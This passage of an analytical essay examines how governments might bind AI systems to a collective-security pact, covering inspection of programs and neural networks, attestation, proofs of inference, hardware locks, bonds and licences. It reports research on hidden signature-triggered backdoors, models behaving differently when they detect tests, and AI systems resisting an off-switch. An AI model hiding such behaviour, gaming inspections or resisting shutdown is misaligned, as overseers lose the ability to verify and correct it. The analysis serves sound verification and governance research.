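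Group size matters too, and the largest game in Tewolde and colleagues' comparison had three players, so all of them had to cooperate to get the full benefit and there was little room to argue over who could safely stay out. In the ten-member example, four governments can free-ride on the other six without letting the attack succeed. A good test would give agents the option to free-ride, make action expensive, and have them decide before an attack whether to join.

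The agents in the games with submitted programs, mediators and payment contracts also could not escape their commitments. The researchers' software ran the programs the players submitted, carried out the mediator's choices and transferred the agreed payments. An agent could not show its opponent one program and run another, or withhold a payment once it had accepted a contract. These experiments therefore test how well models write and read commitments, but not whether a system could escape one. The breaches in the catering experiment don't show that either, because nothing bound those agents to do what they had agreed.

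## What one AI system can learn by inspecting another

Members of a real pact would have to verify for themselves what the others are running. Suppose France sends British inspectors a file that supposedly contains the AI system that will decide whether France joins an embargo. The inspectors need to know what rule the file contains, whether that rule determines what the system does, and whether the machine in Paris is running that file.

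### Reading the rule

If the rule is ordinary code, no tool can correctly report for every program whether it will enforce once the trigger is met. If such a tool existed, France could write a program that ran the tool on the program's own code and then did the opposite of what the tool predicted, so the tool would be wrong about that program. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that this limit applies to every question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

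Inspectors can still judge particular programs correctly, and a pact can reject any program they cannot check. It could require a restricted language with no open-ended loops and no inputs beyond a fixed list. The pact program outlined earlier takes only three inputs: whether the trigger is met, who the aggressor is, and which of the ten members have passed inspection. The aggressor is either an outsider or one of the ten, so there are 2 × 11 × 2¹⁰ = 22,528 possible combinations of inputs, and a laptop can try them all. The fixed list matters because a program that could also read a clock or a private message might pass all 22,528 trials and still break the pact when enforcement is needed.

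However, the line "if M has passed inspection" takes the inspection results as given, and most of the difficulty is in the inspection itself.

Rules that search for proofs are harder to check, because showing that a search fails can take a longer proof than the search itself allows. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search cannot succeed, because the program would then cooperate and the proof would have proved something false. The program therefore defects. Any proof that the search fails and the program defects as a result must be longer than k symbols, because the search would have found a proof within that limit.

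This can stop two otherwise cooperative programs from cooperating with each other. One program in Duclaux and colleagues' collection cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD, the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Against DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, the program finds no such proof and cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove that the other program's search will fail. That is close to proving that the formal system contains no short contradiction, since a contradiction could be used to prove anything, including that DUPOC is CUPOD. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same limit. If it doesn't, DUPOC defects against a program that cooperates with it.

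Governments drafting a pact should therefore avoid clauses that take effect because a search found nothing. Under a clause such as "Impose the embargo unless you can prove that the victim attacked first," the other members would have to prove that a member's search will find no such proof. A member could do so by allowing itself longer proofs than its partner does, but only one of the two can have the higher limit.

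### When the rule is inside a neural network

The code that runs a language model is short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so it reveals little about what the model will do. The behaviour depends on the model's parameters, also called weights, and no single weight corresponds to "enforce if six others are bound". Inspectors with a copy can run the model on any message, but they cannot try every message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of twenty fragments.

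Another AI system might not do much better than human inspectors. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, points out that people share an evolutionary history and are adapted to social life, while separately trained systems may have very little in common. Researchers have mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, but they still can't explain much of its behaviour. A system built from separate modules might be easier to examine, but its owner could still use trustworthy modules for an untrustworthy purpose. Leskelä also suggests that capable systems might redesign themselves to be readable, though a system could secretly change something in its surroundings before doing so. These arguments are conceptual and don't measure what present systems can learn about one another.

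Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Researchers can link some patterns of internal activity to recognisable concepts, and can change a model's output by strengthening or suppressing those patterns. This helps inspectors find what is present in a network, but parties to a pact need assurance that there is no circumstance in which the model would desert, and an unexplained part of the network might make it do so. Duclaux and colleagues (2026) expect interpretability to help systems reason about one another, but say that much remains to be done to bridge the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks.

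There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can hide a behaviour that only a secret input triggers. One of their methods uses digital signatures, which are strings of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. For an inspector who can only question the model, finding an input that reveals the change is as hard as forging a signature. France's model could therefore enforce in every test but stay out when the report of an attack contained a valid signature.

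An inspector who could read the model might notice the added signature check. But for some simple kinds of network, the researchers also showed how to hide a backdoor from inspectors who can read every weight, if some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They did not show this for large language models trained in the usual way.

Defenders may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for some tasks by combining a model's answers to many randomly varied questions, so that a prepared signal loses its effect. The method works only if the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, and judgements about whether a state has committed aggression probably don't.

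Ordinary testing has a similar weakness. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if others observe a system only on test inputs, its owner can change its behaviour on all other inputs without anyone noticing. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the system cannot tell them from real use. Language models may sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A real invasion would be especially hard to imitate in a test.

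The safer design keeps the decision out of the network. A short program in the restricted language could decide whether to enforce, and a language model could plan how. The program would have only 22,528 possible inputs, too few to hide a secret signature. Inspectors would still have to check that the model cannot override the program or carry out its decisions so badly that no enforcement happens.

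### How much transparency cooperation needs

Inspectors will usually learn only some things about a system. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program probabilities for which program its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's text.

They first proved what happens if inspection misses the behaviour that matters. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it submits and any action it likes, it could substitute another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action. If both players can do this, the equilibria in which neither randomises over programs have exactly the same outcomes as the ordinary game's equilibria in which neither randomises over actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

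The proof relies on the fact that an opponent's program can respond only to what it observes. If a player switches to a program that looks the same, the opponent's action doesn't change, so the player can choose its own action freely. Cooperation then fails because defecting against a cooperator yields 3 instead of 2. Publishing thousands of pages about a system would not help if its owner could still change the decisive action without altering any of those pages.

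The proof covers two players, but the same reasoning applies to the ten-member pact. If every government could hide an exception in its model that no inspector could find, then once again either nobody would act or exactly six would act while four free-ride.

Being able to detect some deviations does not guarantee cooperation either. To find out how much information was enough, Duclaux and colleagues returned to their library of eight programs and varied two quantities. One of these, transparency, is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. It ranges from 0, where the signal removes none of the uncertainty, to 1, where it removes all of it. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, which three yes-or-no questions can resolve. At a transparency of 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, roughly the uncertainty among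 three equally likely programs.

A program's caution is the minimum probability it requires before it cooperates. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns at least 80 per cent probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with if the opponent's identity were certain.

The researchers tested two kinds of signal. With behavioural signals, programs are hard to tell apart when they act alike against most opponents. With textual signals, they are hard to tell apart when a few edits would turn one program's code into the other's. The table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared.

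| Caution | Behavioural signals | Textual signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural signals, a caution of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium is mutual defection. At 0.48, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but full cooperation becomes possible and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations settle on defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle and both players cooperate about 20 per cent of the time. If programs require certainty, full cooperation is possible only with full transparency.

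The exact thresholds should not guide a treaty. Each program switches from defecting to cooperating at a fixed probability, which probably helps make the change so sharp. The results also assume that short proofs of failed searches are unavailable. If they are available, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but without a single threshold. More importantly, nobody in the model tries to manipulate the signal, whereas a government planning to desert would try to look like one that wasn't.

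How sure each party to a pact must be that the others will comply depends on what it could gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that verification can be far from perfect when states would rather cooperate than cheat. They consider an agreement not to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They think racing to build it would be so dangerous that each state would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will cooperate with probability p expects 10p from cooperating and 2p + (1 − p) from defecting, so it should cooperate whenever p is at least 1/9.

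A member of an enforcement pact is more tempted to desert. In the ten-member example, a member that secretly deserts while the other nine act gets 5 instead of 3. Suppose inspection would catch it before any attack with probability q. If the pact requires unanimity, catching the deserter releases everyone from the pact and leaves the deserter with 0. Deserting then yields 5(1 − q) on average, which is no better than 3 once q reaches 40 per cent. If six members are enough and outsiders pay a penalty of 3, a deserter that is caught still gets 2, so q has to reach 67 per cent. Without the penalty, even certain detection would not deter a member from deserting, because it could free-ride openly.

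Imperfect inspection can therefore support a pact, provided the inspectors have a reasonable chance of catching deliberate cheating as well as honest mistakes. If a backdoor is well hidden, the chance of detecting it, q, could be close to 0.

### Checking that the inspected system is the one running

France could give the inspectors an honest file and run a different one. Attestation provides cryptographic evidence against such a switch, usually by relying on a secret signing key that the manufacturer built into a chip. The inspectors first compute a hash of the file they examined, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight. They then send the machine in Paris a fresh random number, so that France can't replay an old answer. The chip computes the hash of the software and weights the machine has loaded, and signs it together with the number. If the signature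 is valid and the two hashes match, the inspectors have evidence that the machine has loaded the right file.

This adds little to the cost of running a model. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that turning on the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent. Members would also have to pay for suitable chips and for checking the software around the model.

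Trusting the chip is harder to justify. Its manufacturer has to keep the signing keys safe, and may be based in a member state or in the aggressor's country. France also has physical possession of the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) extracted attestation keys from recent Intel server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment, placed between the processor and its memory. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement about what a machine is running. Inspectors could seal or guard the machines, but that would be much more intrusive than exchanging files.

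Cryptographic proofs of inference (running a trained model) do not depend on a trusted chip. France publishes a sealed fingerprint of its model's weights. When the model produces an output, France provides a mathematical proof that those weights gave that output from a stated input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the other members can check it without learning anything more about the weights.

Producing these proofs takes much longer than running the model. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Methods have probably improved since, but the largest models are far bigger than the one tested. The delay hardly matters for a single decision to impose an embargo, but if managing the embargo required 1,000 outputs, proving them at 15 minutes each would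 take more than ten days on the same equipment. Proving the run of a short pact program would take far less work.

Attestation can reassure members before an attack, whereas a proof of inference exists only after the model has run. Both tie a computation to a particular file, but members still need evidence that the computation controls the embargo. Neither method shows that the inspected rule is a good one, or that France has no second machine with authority over its customs officers.

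### What inspection gives away

Members also have reasons not to open their systems to inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to show whether a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

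Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and success is immediately obvious. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The attempt itself costs k. Let S be the total value that a deal would save the two states, G the arming state's gain from successful arming compared with being caught, and δ the weight that both give to the next period. If the arming state admits no inspectors, a deal is possible only if

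δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the most the arming state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 4, G = 20 and k = 0.5, τ must be at least 29 per cent. If satellites and spies would detect only 20 per cent of attempts, the deal needs inspectors. But if the inspectors' reports would make the watching state prefer attacking to keeping the deal, no deal is possible with inspectors either.

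Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the same years as the League's failure over Ethiopia. France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would have exposed weaknesses in its own forces. The most successful arms limits of the period covered only the building of large warships, which governments could verify by espionage. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors although, according to Coe and Vaynman, it had nothing to hide. It believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

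Collective security makes the problem worse, because the future aggressor may be one of the members entitled to inspect. If members exchange complete models, any member can copy the others' models or privately search for inputs that make those models fail. Even a short pact program reveals its quorum and exceptions, which would help an aggressor work out how many members to bribe. But some of this information has to be public, because an aggressor that knows nothing about the pact has no reason to fear it.

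Better technology doesn't necessarily ease the trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) lists three things to consider about a new technology: how much it lets states observe without cooperation, whether they can demonstrate control over the information they share, and how it affects concealment. Zero-knowledge proofs do well on the second, because the inspected party can limit what a proof reveals. But they don't stop other members from learning more by other means.

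*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs. Even summary attestations about chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could combine them with power consumption data, satellite images and hiring records. The rival could also keep the data until better AI systems could extract more from it. Daley therefore wants systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what others collected and kept. He notes that researchers have reduced leakage of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this can be done across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

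Cryptography also cannot determine how much doubt members should accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but that limitation alone did not determine how many inspections were needed. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Members of a pact could have the same argument over whether a model that passes 95 per cent of its checks counts as bound.

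### Disclosing only to members that are bound

A state might accept inspection if it could be sure that the inspector would not exploit what it learned. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) make this assurance part of the commitment.

They illustrate the problem with two countries in dispute over territory. The first proposes a division, and if the second rejects it, they fight. Only the second country knows whether its army is weak or strong and which of two places is its weak point. Suppose that in a surprise attack, the first country would gain 2 if it struck the weak point and lose 3 if it struck the other place. If it has to guess, it would lose 0.5 on average, so it does not attack. But inspectors who assessed the army would also find the weak point, and the first country could then attack for a certain gain of 2.

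The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, even if its army is strong and it would like to prove this. If the first country thinks the army is unlikely to be strong, it proposes a division that only a weak opponent would accept. A strong opponent then fights, although both countries could have done better with a settlement that reflected their real strength.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player's device examines the other players' devices before revealing anything. It shares its private information only with players with the agreed devices, which carry out the settlement and do not exploit what they learn. If one player submits a different device, the others punish that player and share their information only among themselves. The secrecy matters because a punishment may work only while its target is uncertain about the others' strengths and weaknesses.

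DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these devices. In equilibrium, the players can sustain any possible outcome of the game that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others punished it, given what it knows about itself. An earlier result without verified disclosure covered only outcomes in which no player would gain by lying about its private information. Verified disclosure removes that restriction. They also extend Oesterheld's method, in which programs run one another, to produce programs that come close to these equilibria.

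This answers only part of the objection about security. Inspectors must be able to read each device before they can read the secrets behind it, which is feasible for a short pact program stored separately from a country's military plans. In a neural network, the rule and the secrets may be in the same weights, in which case an inspector would have to see both at once. A zero-knowledge proof might show that the army is strong without revealing the weak point, but somebody would first have to turn "strong" into a statement that a computer can prove from trustworthy data.

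DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve and say that current systems lack these abilities. Their model also assumes that the device controls everything its owner does with the information. A government's program might be unable to order an attack on the weak point, but the government's generals could still read the inspectors' report and order one.

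## What would hold an AI system to its commitment

France could show inspectors a genuine pact program, prove that its machine is running that program, and replace the program a week later. The pact works only if the same program is still running when an attack comes, perhaps ten years later, and its output determines what France does. Meeting those conditions requires France to give up control of something, such as the program, the machine, a sum of money or the customs service.

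Leskelä lists six ways in which AI systems might make their commitments credible. Two of them, readable designs and repeated dealings, have already come up. The others are a simple automatic device, an arbitrator that the parties build together, a network of parties that vouch for one another, and a delegate with different incentives. Leskelä asks whether each could support many kinds of promise, work for AI systems of any design, and be worth the resources it would take. None clearly passes all three tests.

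### A separate device that acts alone

A commitment is easier to check when a very simple device carries it out. Every member's central bank could install a small sealed computer that blocks all payments to an aggressor once the trigger is met and at least six members are bound. The AI system that advises the government would have no connection to it. The computer would control only this one action, and France could undo the block by breaking the seal or cutting off the power. The computer would cost little. The main drawback for France is that it could not delay the embargo for a week of talks.

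Leskelä's examples of commitment devices include companies that invest irreversibly in one strategy, armies that mobilise troops they can't recall without doing themselves too much harm, and the automatic nuclear retaliation systems that the Soviet Union presumably built.

However, the intelligent agent surrounding the device can still arrange things so that the device has little effect. A French government that expected to stay out could move its trade with the likely aggressor to banks the computer doesn't control. Leskelä also doubts that simple devices could express most of the contracts parties would want. A sealed computer can count to six and block a list of payments, but it can't impose sanctions in proportion to an attack. Members could make only the first step automatic and decide the rest later, but then the first step is the only response an aggressor could be sure of facing.

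### Arbitrators, go-betweens and delegates

If AI systems can't understand one another, they might pool their resources to build a much more capable system that can. This system, Leskelä's arbitrator, would have no aims of its own. It would examine each party and report whether that party intends to keep its word. Because all the parties would monitor its construction, none could easily bias it in secret.

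An arbitrator of this kind tells Britain whether France is sincere today, but it cannot stop France from changing its mind later. If the arbitrator also commanded forces, it could punish France, but it would then be a dominant enforcer, with the same dangers as Hobbes's sovereign.

Running the arbitrator might be very expensive, and it would have to keep growing as the members' systems improved. In the ten-member example, action by all ten is worth 30 points in total when an attack comes, so an arbitrator that costs more than that is not worth having. The members could prevent free-riding on the expense by having the arbitrator decline to vouch for anyone who hadn't paid. Leskelä suggests that the parties might stop needing the arbitrator once they had made their most valuable agreements. That seems less likely for an enforcement pact, because its members need to know year after year that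 the others are still bound.

Even an arbitrator more intelligent than an AI system might not be able to predict what the system will do. Leskelä points out that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on the system's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

A network of go-betweens would take fewer resources. If Britain's system shares many components with Canada's, and Canada's has a long history with France's, Canada can vouch for each to the other. But trust weakens with each link. If each of three links is 90 per cent reliable, independently of the others, the chain is only 73 per cent reliable. A go-between may also have its own reasons to lie, and again nothing stops France from changing its mind.

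Delegation locks in the aims of whoever makes the decision. A company can appoint a manager whose only task is to keep it in a market regardless of profits, which gives rivals less hope of driving it out. A government could likewise hand its sanctions policy to a system built only to carry out the pact. Like Schelling's agent with an irreversible instruction, the system binds the government only if nobody can remove or retrain it, so delegation also requires a way to prevent that.

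### Collateral

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a related problem. Suppose the United States were about to acquire AI powerful enough to destroy its rivals as independent states. Those rivals might attack first unless they believed the United States would hold back. A public promise would give it a reason to do so, because breaking the promise would damage its reputation while keeping it would carry no penalty. But Patell and Guest doubt that reputation would restrain a state that no longer needed anyone else. Spending money it could not recover would not help either, since the money would be gone whether or not the state kept its word.

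Escrow might secure a commitment, because a third party holds an asset and returns it only if the state keeps its word, like the neutral bank in the earlier example of self-binding. In the meantime, the owner gives up some or all use of the asset and risks the holder misjudging its conduct. Patell and Guest consider escrow speculative, along with two devices for locking or disabling weapons and other assets. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of the three today.

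The size of the bond needed to deter a breach depends on the chance of detecting it. Suppose a member posts a bond of 100 and others would detect a breach 60 per cent of the time. Breaking the promise then costs 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average, so the bond deters only breaches worth less than 60. To deter a breach worth 80, the members would have to raise the bond to more than 133 or the chance of detection to more than 80 per cent. Patell and Guest assume certain detection in their model, so the bond there only has to match the gain from a breach.

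These figures are not discouraging for an ordinary member of a pact. In the ten-member example, a member saves 2 by staying out while enough others act, so a bond of 4 is enough if the chance of detection is 60 per cent. Everyone would notice if a government openly declined to join an embargo, but the lower figure is more realistic for a government that joined and then enforced the embargo badly.

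If the other members share a forfeited bond, each has a reason to accuse an honest partner. Destroying the bond removes that incentive.

Patell and Guest raise three difficulties with escrow. The first is when to return the deposit, because a state could wait to break its promise until it had its money back. They suggest depositing something the owner can keep using, such as AI chips in a foreign country, which the owner would run remotely and the host could seize or destroy after a breach. The second is agreeing on an amount large enough to matter but small enough for a government to accept. The third is theft, since a state strong enough to overwhelm its rivals might simply take the deposit back. The host could destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike the host and the victim at once.

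In a collective security pact, the host might be the aggressor, and it would then hold its neighbours' chips hostage. Members could limit the damage by spreading each deposit across several countries.

They could also replace the host with a smart contract, a program on a shared digital ledger that holds money and pays it out according to its code. Lobbying for leniency would not work unless the code gave someone the power to change the contract. But the contract can hold only assets that the ledger controls, and it needs outside reports to establish whether France has closed its ports to the aggressor's ships.

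### Hardware that runs only approved code

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building enforcement into the AI hardware. Each chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which would check everything going in and out of the chip and block any computation that broke a set of rules. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys the chip uses to prove its identity. It could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

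Whoever can sign new rules can unlock the chips. That could be the owner alone, which would bind nobody, or a group of states jointly. Petrie and colleagues also describe a middle option that closely resembles a conditional commitment. An owner could commit its chips for a fixed period to rules that even it could not revoke during that time, and the chips could prove this to others. Two parties could each agree to do this if the other did.

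They concede that the "if" is difficult to build into the hardware, and suggest that the parties take turns binding their chips. If France and Britain have 1,000 chips each and bind 100 at a time, neither is ever more than 100 chips ahead of the other. The parties could also promise to renew their commitments well before they expire. If one-year commitments were due for renewal after nine months, a member that planned to leave would give the others three months' warning.

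How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for verifying claims, but a guarantee about future use needs one that disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for the weaker standard of revealing tampering, comparing it to International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which verify that states are not diverting nuclear material. For a pact, that standard would be adequate if a member tampered years before an attack, when the others could still respond, but it would be of little use if the member tampered on the day it attacked.

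None of this hardware is ready. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI chips and places both the sealed processor and built-in off-switches among those that still need research and development. One design that Ansari describes would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip and use less than 1 per cent of its area. Time is a larger obstacle than chip area. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take between eighteen months and four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to become sufficiently common.

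A lock that several states control could end up binding all of them but one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a state that secretly discovers how to free its own chips from the rules. If changing the rules requires every state's signature, that state can also veto the changes the others want to make in response. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states. A state that left openly would have to manufacture chips without the lock, which would take longer and give the others time to react.

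### Locks that restrain and locks that compel

Most of these proposals are meant to stop something from happening, whereas members of an enforcement pact have to act. A chip that blocks forbidden computations can preserve the pact program, but it can't carry out an embargo.

An active shield, the second of Patell and Guest's speculative devices, is a weapon with a built-in lock that opens only when its owner is under attack. It has the same difficulty, because an owner whose shield has unlocked may still decide not to fire. The locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent, although they restrain individuals and not the state. To be convincing, shields would have to make up a large share of the arsenal, and other states would have to know that the owner was not building unlocked replacements. A simpler version would disable a missile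 that entered a forbidden area, since a missile can detect its location more easily than it can determine who started a war. A pact could use such weapons to make its members less dangerous to one another.

Their third device, automatic degradation, is easier to adapt. It would lock or destroy a state's important assets, for instance by cutting power to its military data centres, if that state struck first. A pact could reverse the condition so that a member lost the assets if it failed to join the enforcement. The member would then have a strong reason to join, but it could still refuse.

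Chip licences could work this way. Petrie and colleagues note that an owner can block any shutdown command sent to its chips, so the only reliable off-switch is a licence that expires unless someone renews it. Ansari describes a scheme in which chips without a valid licence fall to 1 per cent of their normal performance. Each member's chips could need a new licence every month, signed by at least five of the other nine members, who should sign only for members that are meeting their obligations. If they followed that rule, a government that stayed out of an embargo would lose nearly all its computing power within a month.

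This arrangement makes second-order free-riding less of a problem, because withholding a signature takes no effort, unlike imposing an embargo. A member that relied on the deserter's services might still sign, and five such members would be enough for the deserter to escape punishment. If all nine had to sign, though, an aggressor inside the pact could shut down its victim's computers by itself, whereas with a threshold of five it needs four accomplices. Ansari rates control by several governments as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one of them doesn't respond.

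Patell and Guest give a diplomatic precedent for making punishment the default. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Governments still had to apply the sanctions themselves.

### Affiliates, copies and successors

A member can keep its own promise while an entity it controls does what the promise forbids. For example, France's pact program might impose an embargo while a foreign company that the French state owns keeps trading. A member that wants to attack could also have an unbound partner carry out the attack, so that the pact program never identifies the member as X.

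Contracts usually address this by making members liable for their affiliates. France's bond would then cover the conduct of anything that France owns, funds or directs. The drafters have to decide how much influence amounts to control. A narrow definition would miss some affiliates, while under a broad one France could lose its bond because a subsidiary ignored its orders. Affiliates also make breaches harder to trace. If the chance of detection falls from 60 to 20 per cent, a bond of 100 deters only breaches worth less than 20, down from 60, and the members would need a bond of 300 to deter the same breaches as before.

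With AI systems, the affiliate may be an unbound copy of the member's own system. A government might claim that it had lost some of its chips and run the copy on those. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the authorities could refuse to license the missing chips and prove to the other members that they had done so. Older chips leave a bigger gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips already in use, including some that can't produce attestations, will keep working for years after new ones come with controls.

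Successors are harder to deal with, because a member that honours every restriction on its present system may be training an unrestricted replacement. Patell and Guest discuss requiring each AI system to help build a new one only if the new one will carry the same restriction. They consider this extremely difficult. Developers can't yet reliably steer the behaviour of one generation, let alone a long series of them. A rule that persisted through every generation would persist even if it turned out to be a mistake, and someone could use the same technique to make a malicious rule permanent.

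Alternatively, the penalty could apply to building an unrestricted successor, so that a member would lose its deposit or its licences if the others discovered the project. No AI system would have to police its own replacement, but the other members would have to find a secret data centre, which is a much larger task than inspecting the system France has declared.

### Arrangements made before the inspection

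A member might also prepare a way out of its commitment before inspectors examine its program. It could sign a secret agreement to supply the aggressor, or start a separate process that will later undo the pact program's work. Inspectors may then find nothing wrong with the pact program, because the exception is outside it.

Leskelä thinks requiring parties to reveal everything relevant about their surroundings would be impossibly strict, since even tiny differences in what they know could matter. A pact can instead require members to declare certain kinds of existing agreements, and cancel the protection of any member found to have an undeclared one.

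Repeated inspections also help. If each visit has a 20 per cent chance of uncovering a hidden arrangement, five independent visits have a 67 per cent chance. But five teams looking in the same places with the same tools may all miss the same thing, in which case the later visits add almost nothing. Members should therefore vary their inspectors and methods. Even then, inspectors may not discover an oral promise between two ministers until one of them acts on it.

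### Changing the surroundings

A rule can also lose its effect even if no one changes it. Suppose the pact program controls the French customs service, and the government later transfers responsibility for oil imports to an agency outside that service. The program will still order the embargo and the customs officers will still obey, but oil will keep arriving through the other agency.

Petrie and colleagues describe a similar limitation of hardware. A locked chip cannot detect how people use its results elsewhere. Rules about the size or capability of an AI system may therefore miss a larger system made of several smaller ones, each of which complies. They suggest setting the limits cautiously and having developers report the purpose of each model, so that a regulator can assess the combined system.

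Drafters could define the obligation by its result. Instead of "the customs service will stop oil shipments", the pact could read "oil exports to the aggressor will fall by 90 per cent within a month". That would cover the new agency and any other unforeseen channel. However, France would be responsible for smugglers it couldn't stop, and the members would need reliable trade figures during a war. A pact could combine the two approaches by specifying the action, requiring members to keep the means of carrying it out, and providing for regular inspections of those means. A member might still give up a capability for good reasons, for example by closing an old naval base, and someone would have to decide whether that was a breach.

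### Outgrowing the penalty

A bond that deters a member today may be too small to deter it later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem and point out that powerful AI could produce so much wealth that a sum that now seems very large would hardly matter. Reputation has the same weakness. Leskelä notes that a party that intends to break its word when the stakes are high has every reason to be honest while they are low.

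Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI could cause unusually large shifts in power, because systems tend to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may help build better systems. The paper is about conflict between AI systems and humanity, but much of its reasoning applies to any parties whose strength depends on AI. A party that expects to become much stronger can't easily make a credible promise to keep a bargain it made while weak, so its rivals may prefer to fight before it gains that strength.

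The obvious remedy is to require a larger deposit every year as the member grows. With the same bond of 100 and a 60 per cent chance of detection, a member that breaks the pact loses 60 on average. Suppose that breaking it would gain the member 30 this year and that this gain doubles every year. After one year the gain is 60, and the bond no longer deters. After two years it is 120, and the bond would have to be more than 200. A missed payment is certain to be noticed, so a member that refused to increase its deposit would lose the full 100 rather than 60 on average. But it would accept even that loss once breaking the pact was worth more than 100, so each increase has to come before the gain exceeds the deposit already held.

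Patell and Guest suggest depositing assets that powerful AI would not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. Choosing assets that keep their value is sensible, but the prospect of losing artefacts seems unlikely to deter a government from conquest.

Increasing the deposit works best when power changes gradually. Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties may be able to keep adjusting a bargain as power shifts continuously. Sudden changes are more dangerous because a member could break the pact before anyone asked it for a larger deposit. This could happen if the gain from a breach jumped from 30 to 300 between two annual payments.

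The member's aims may change too. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival compares the damage from fighting now with the damage it would suffer if a now-peaceful state gained overwhelming power and then became aggressive. If those losses are 10 and 50, the rival prefers to fight if it thinks the chance of this change is above 20 per cent (10/50). A bond large enough to deter the present government may be too small to deter a later one that values conquest more.

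Accepting a lock also changes the balance of power. In Goldstein's example, AI systems that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, so they might resist it even if they had no quarrel at the time. Governments would have the same reason to object to licences on their chips. If all ten members accepted the licences together, none would be singled out, but those that relied most on AI would still give the others the most power over them.

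## How an automatic pact would decide that an attack has happened

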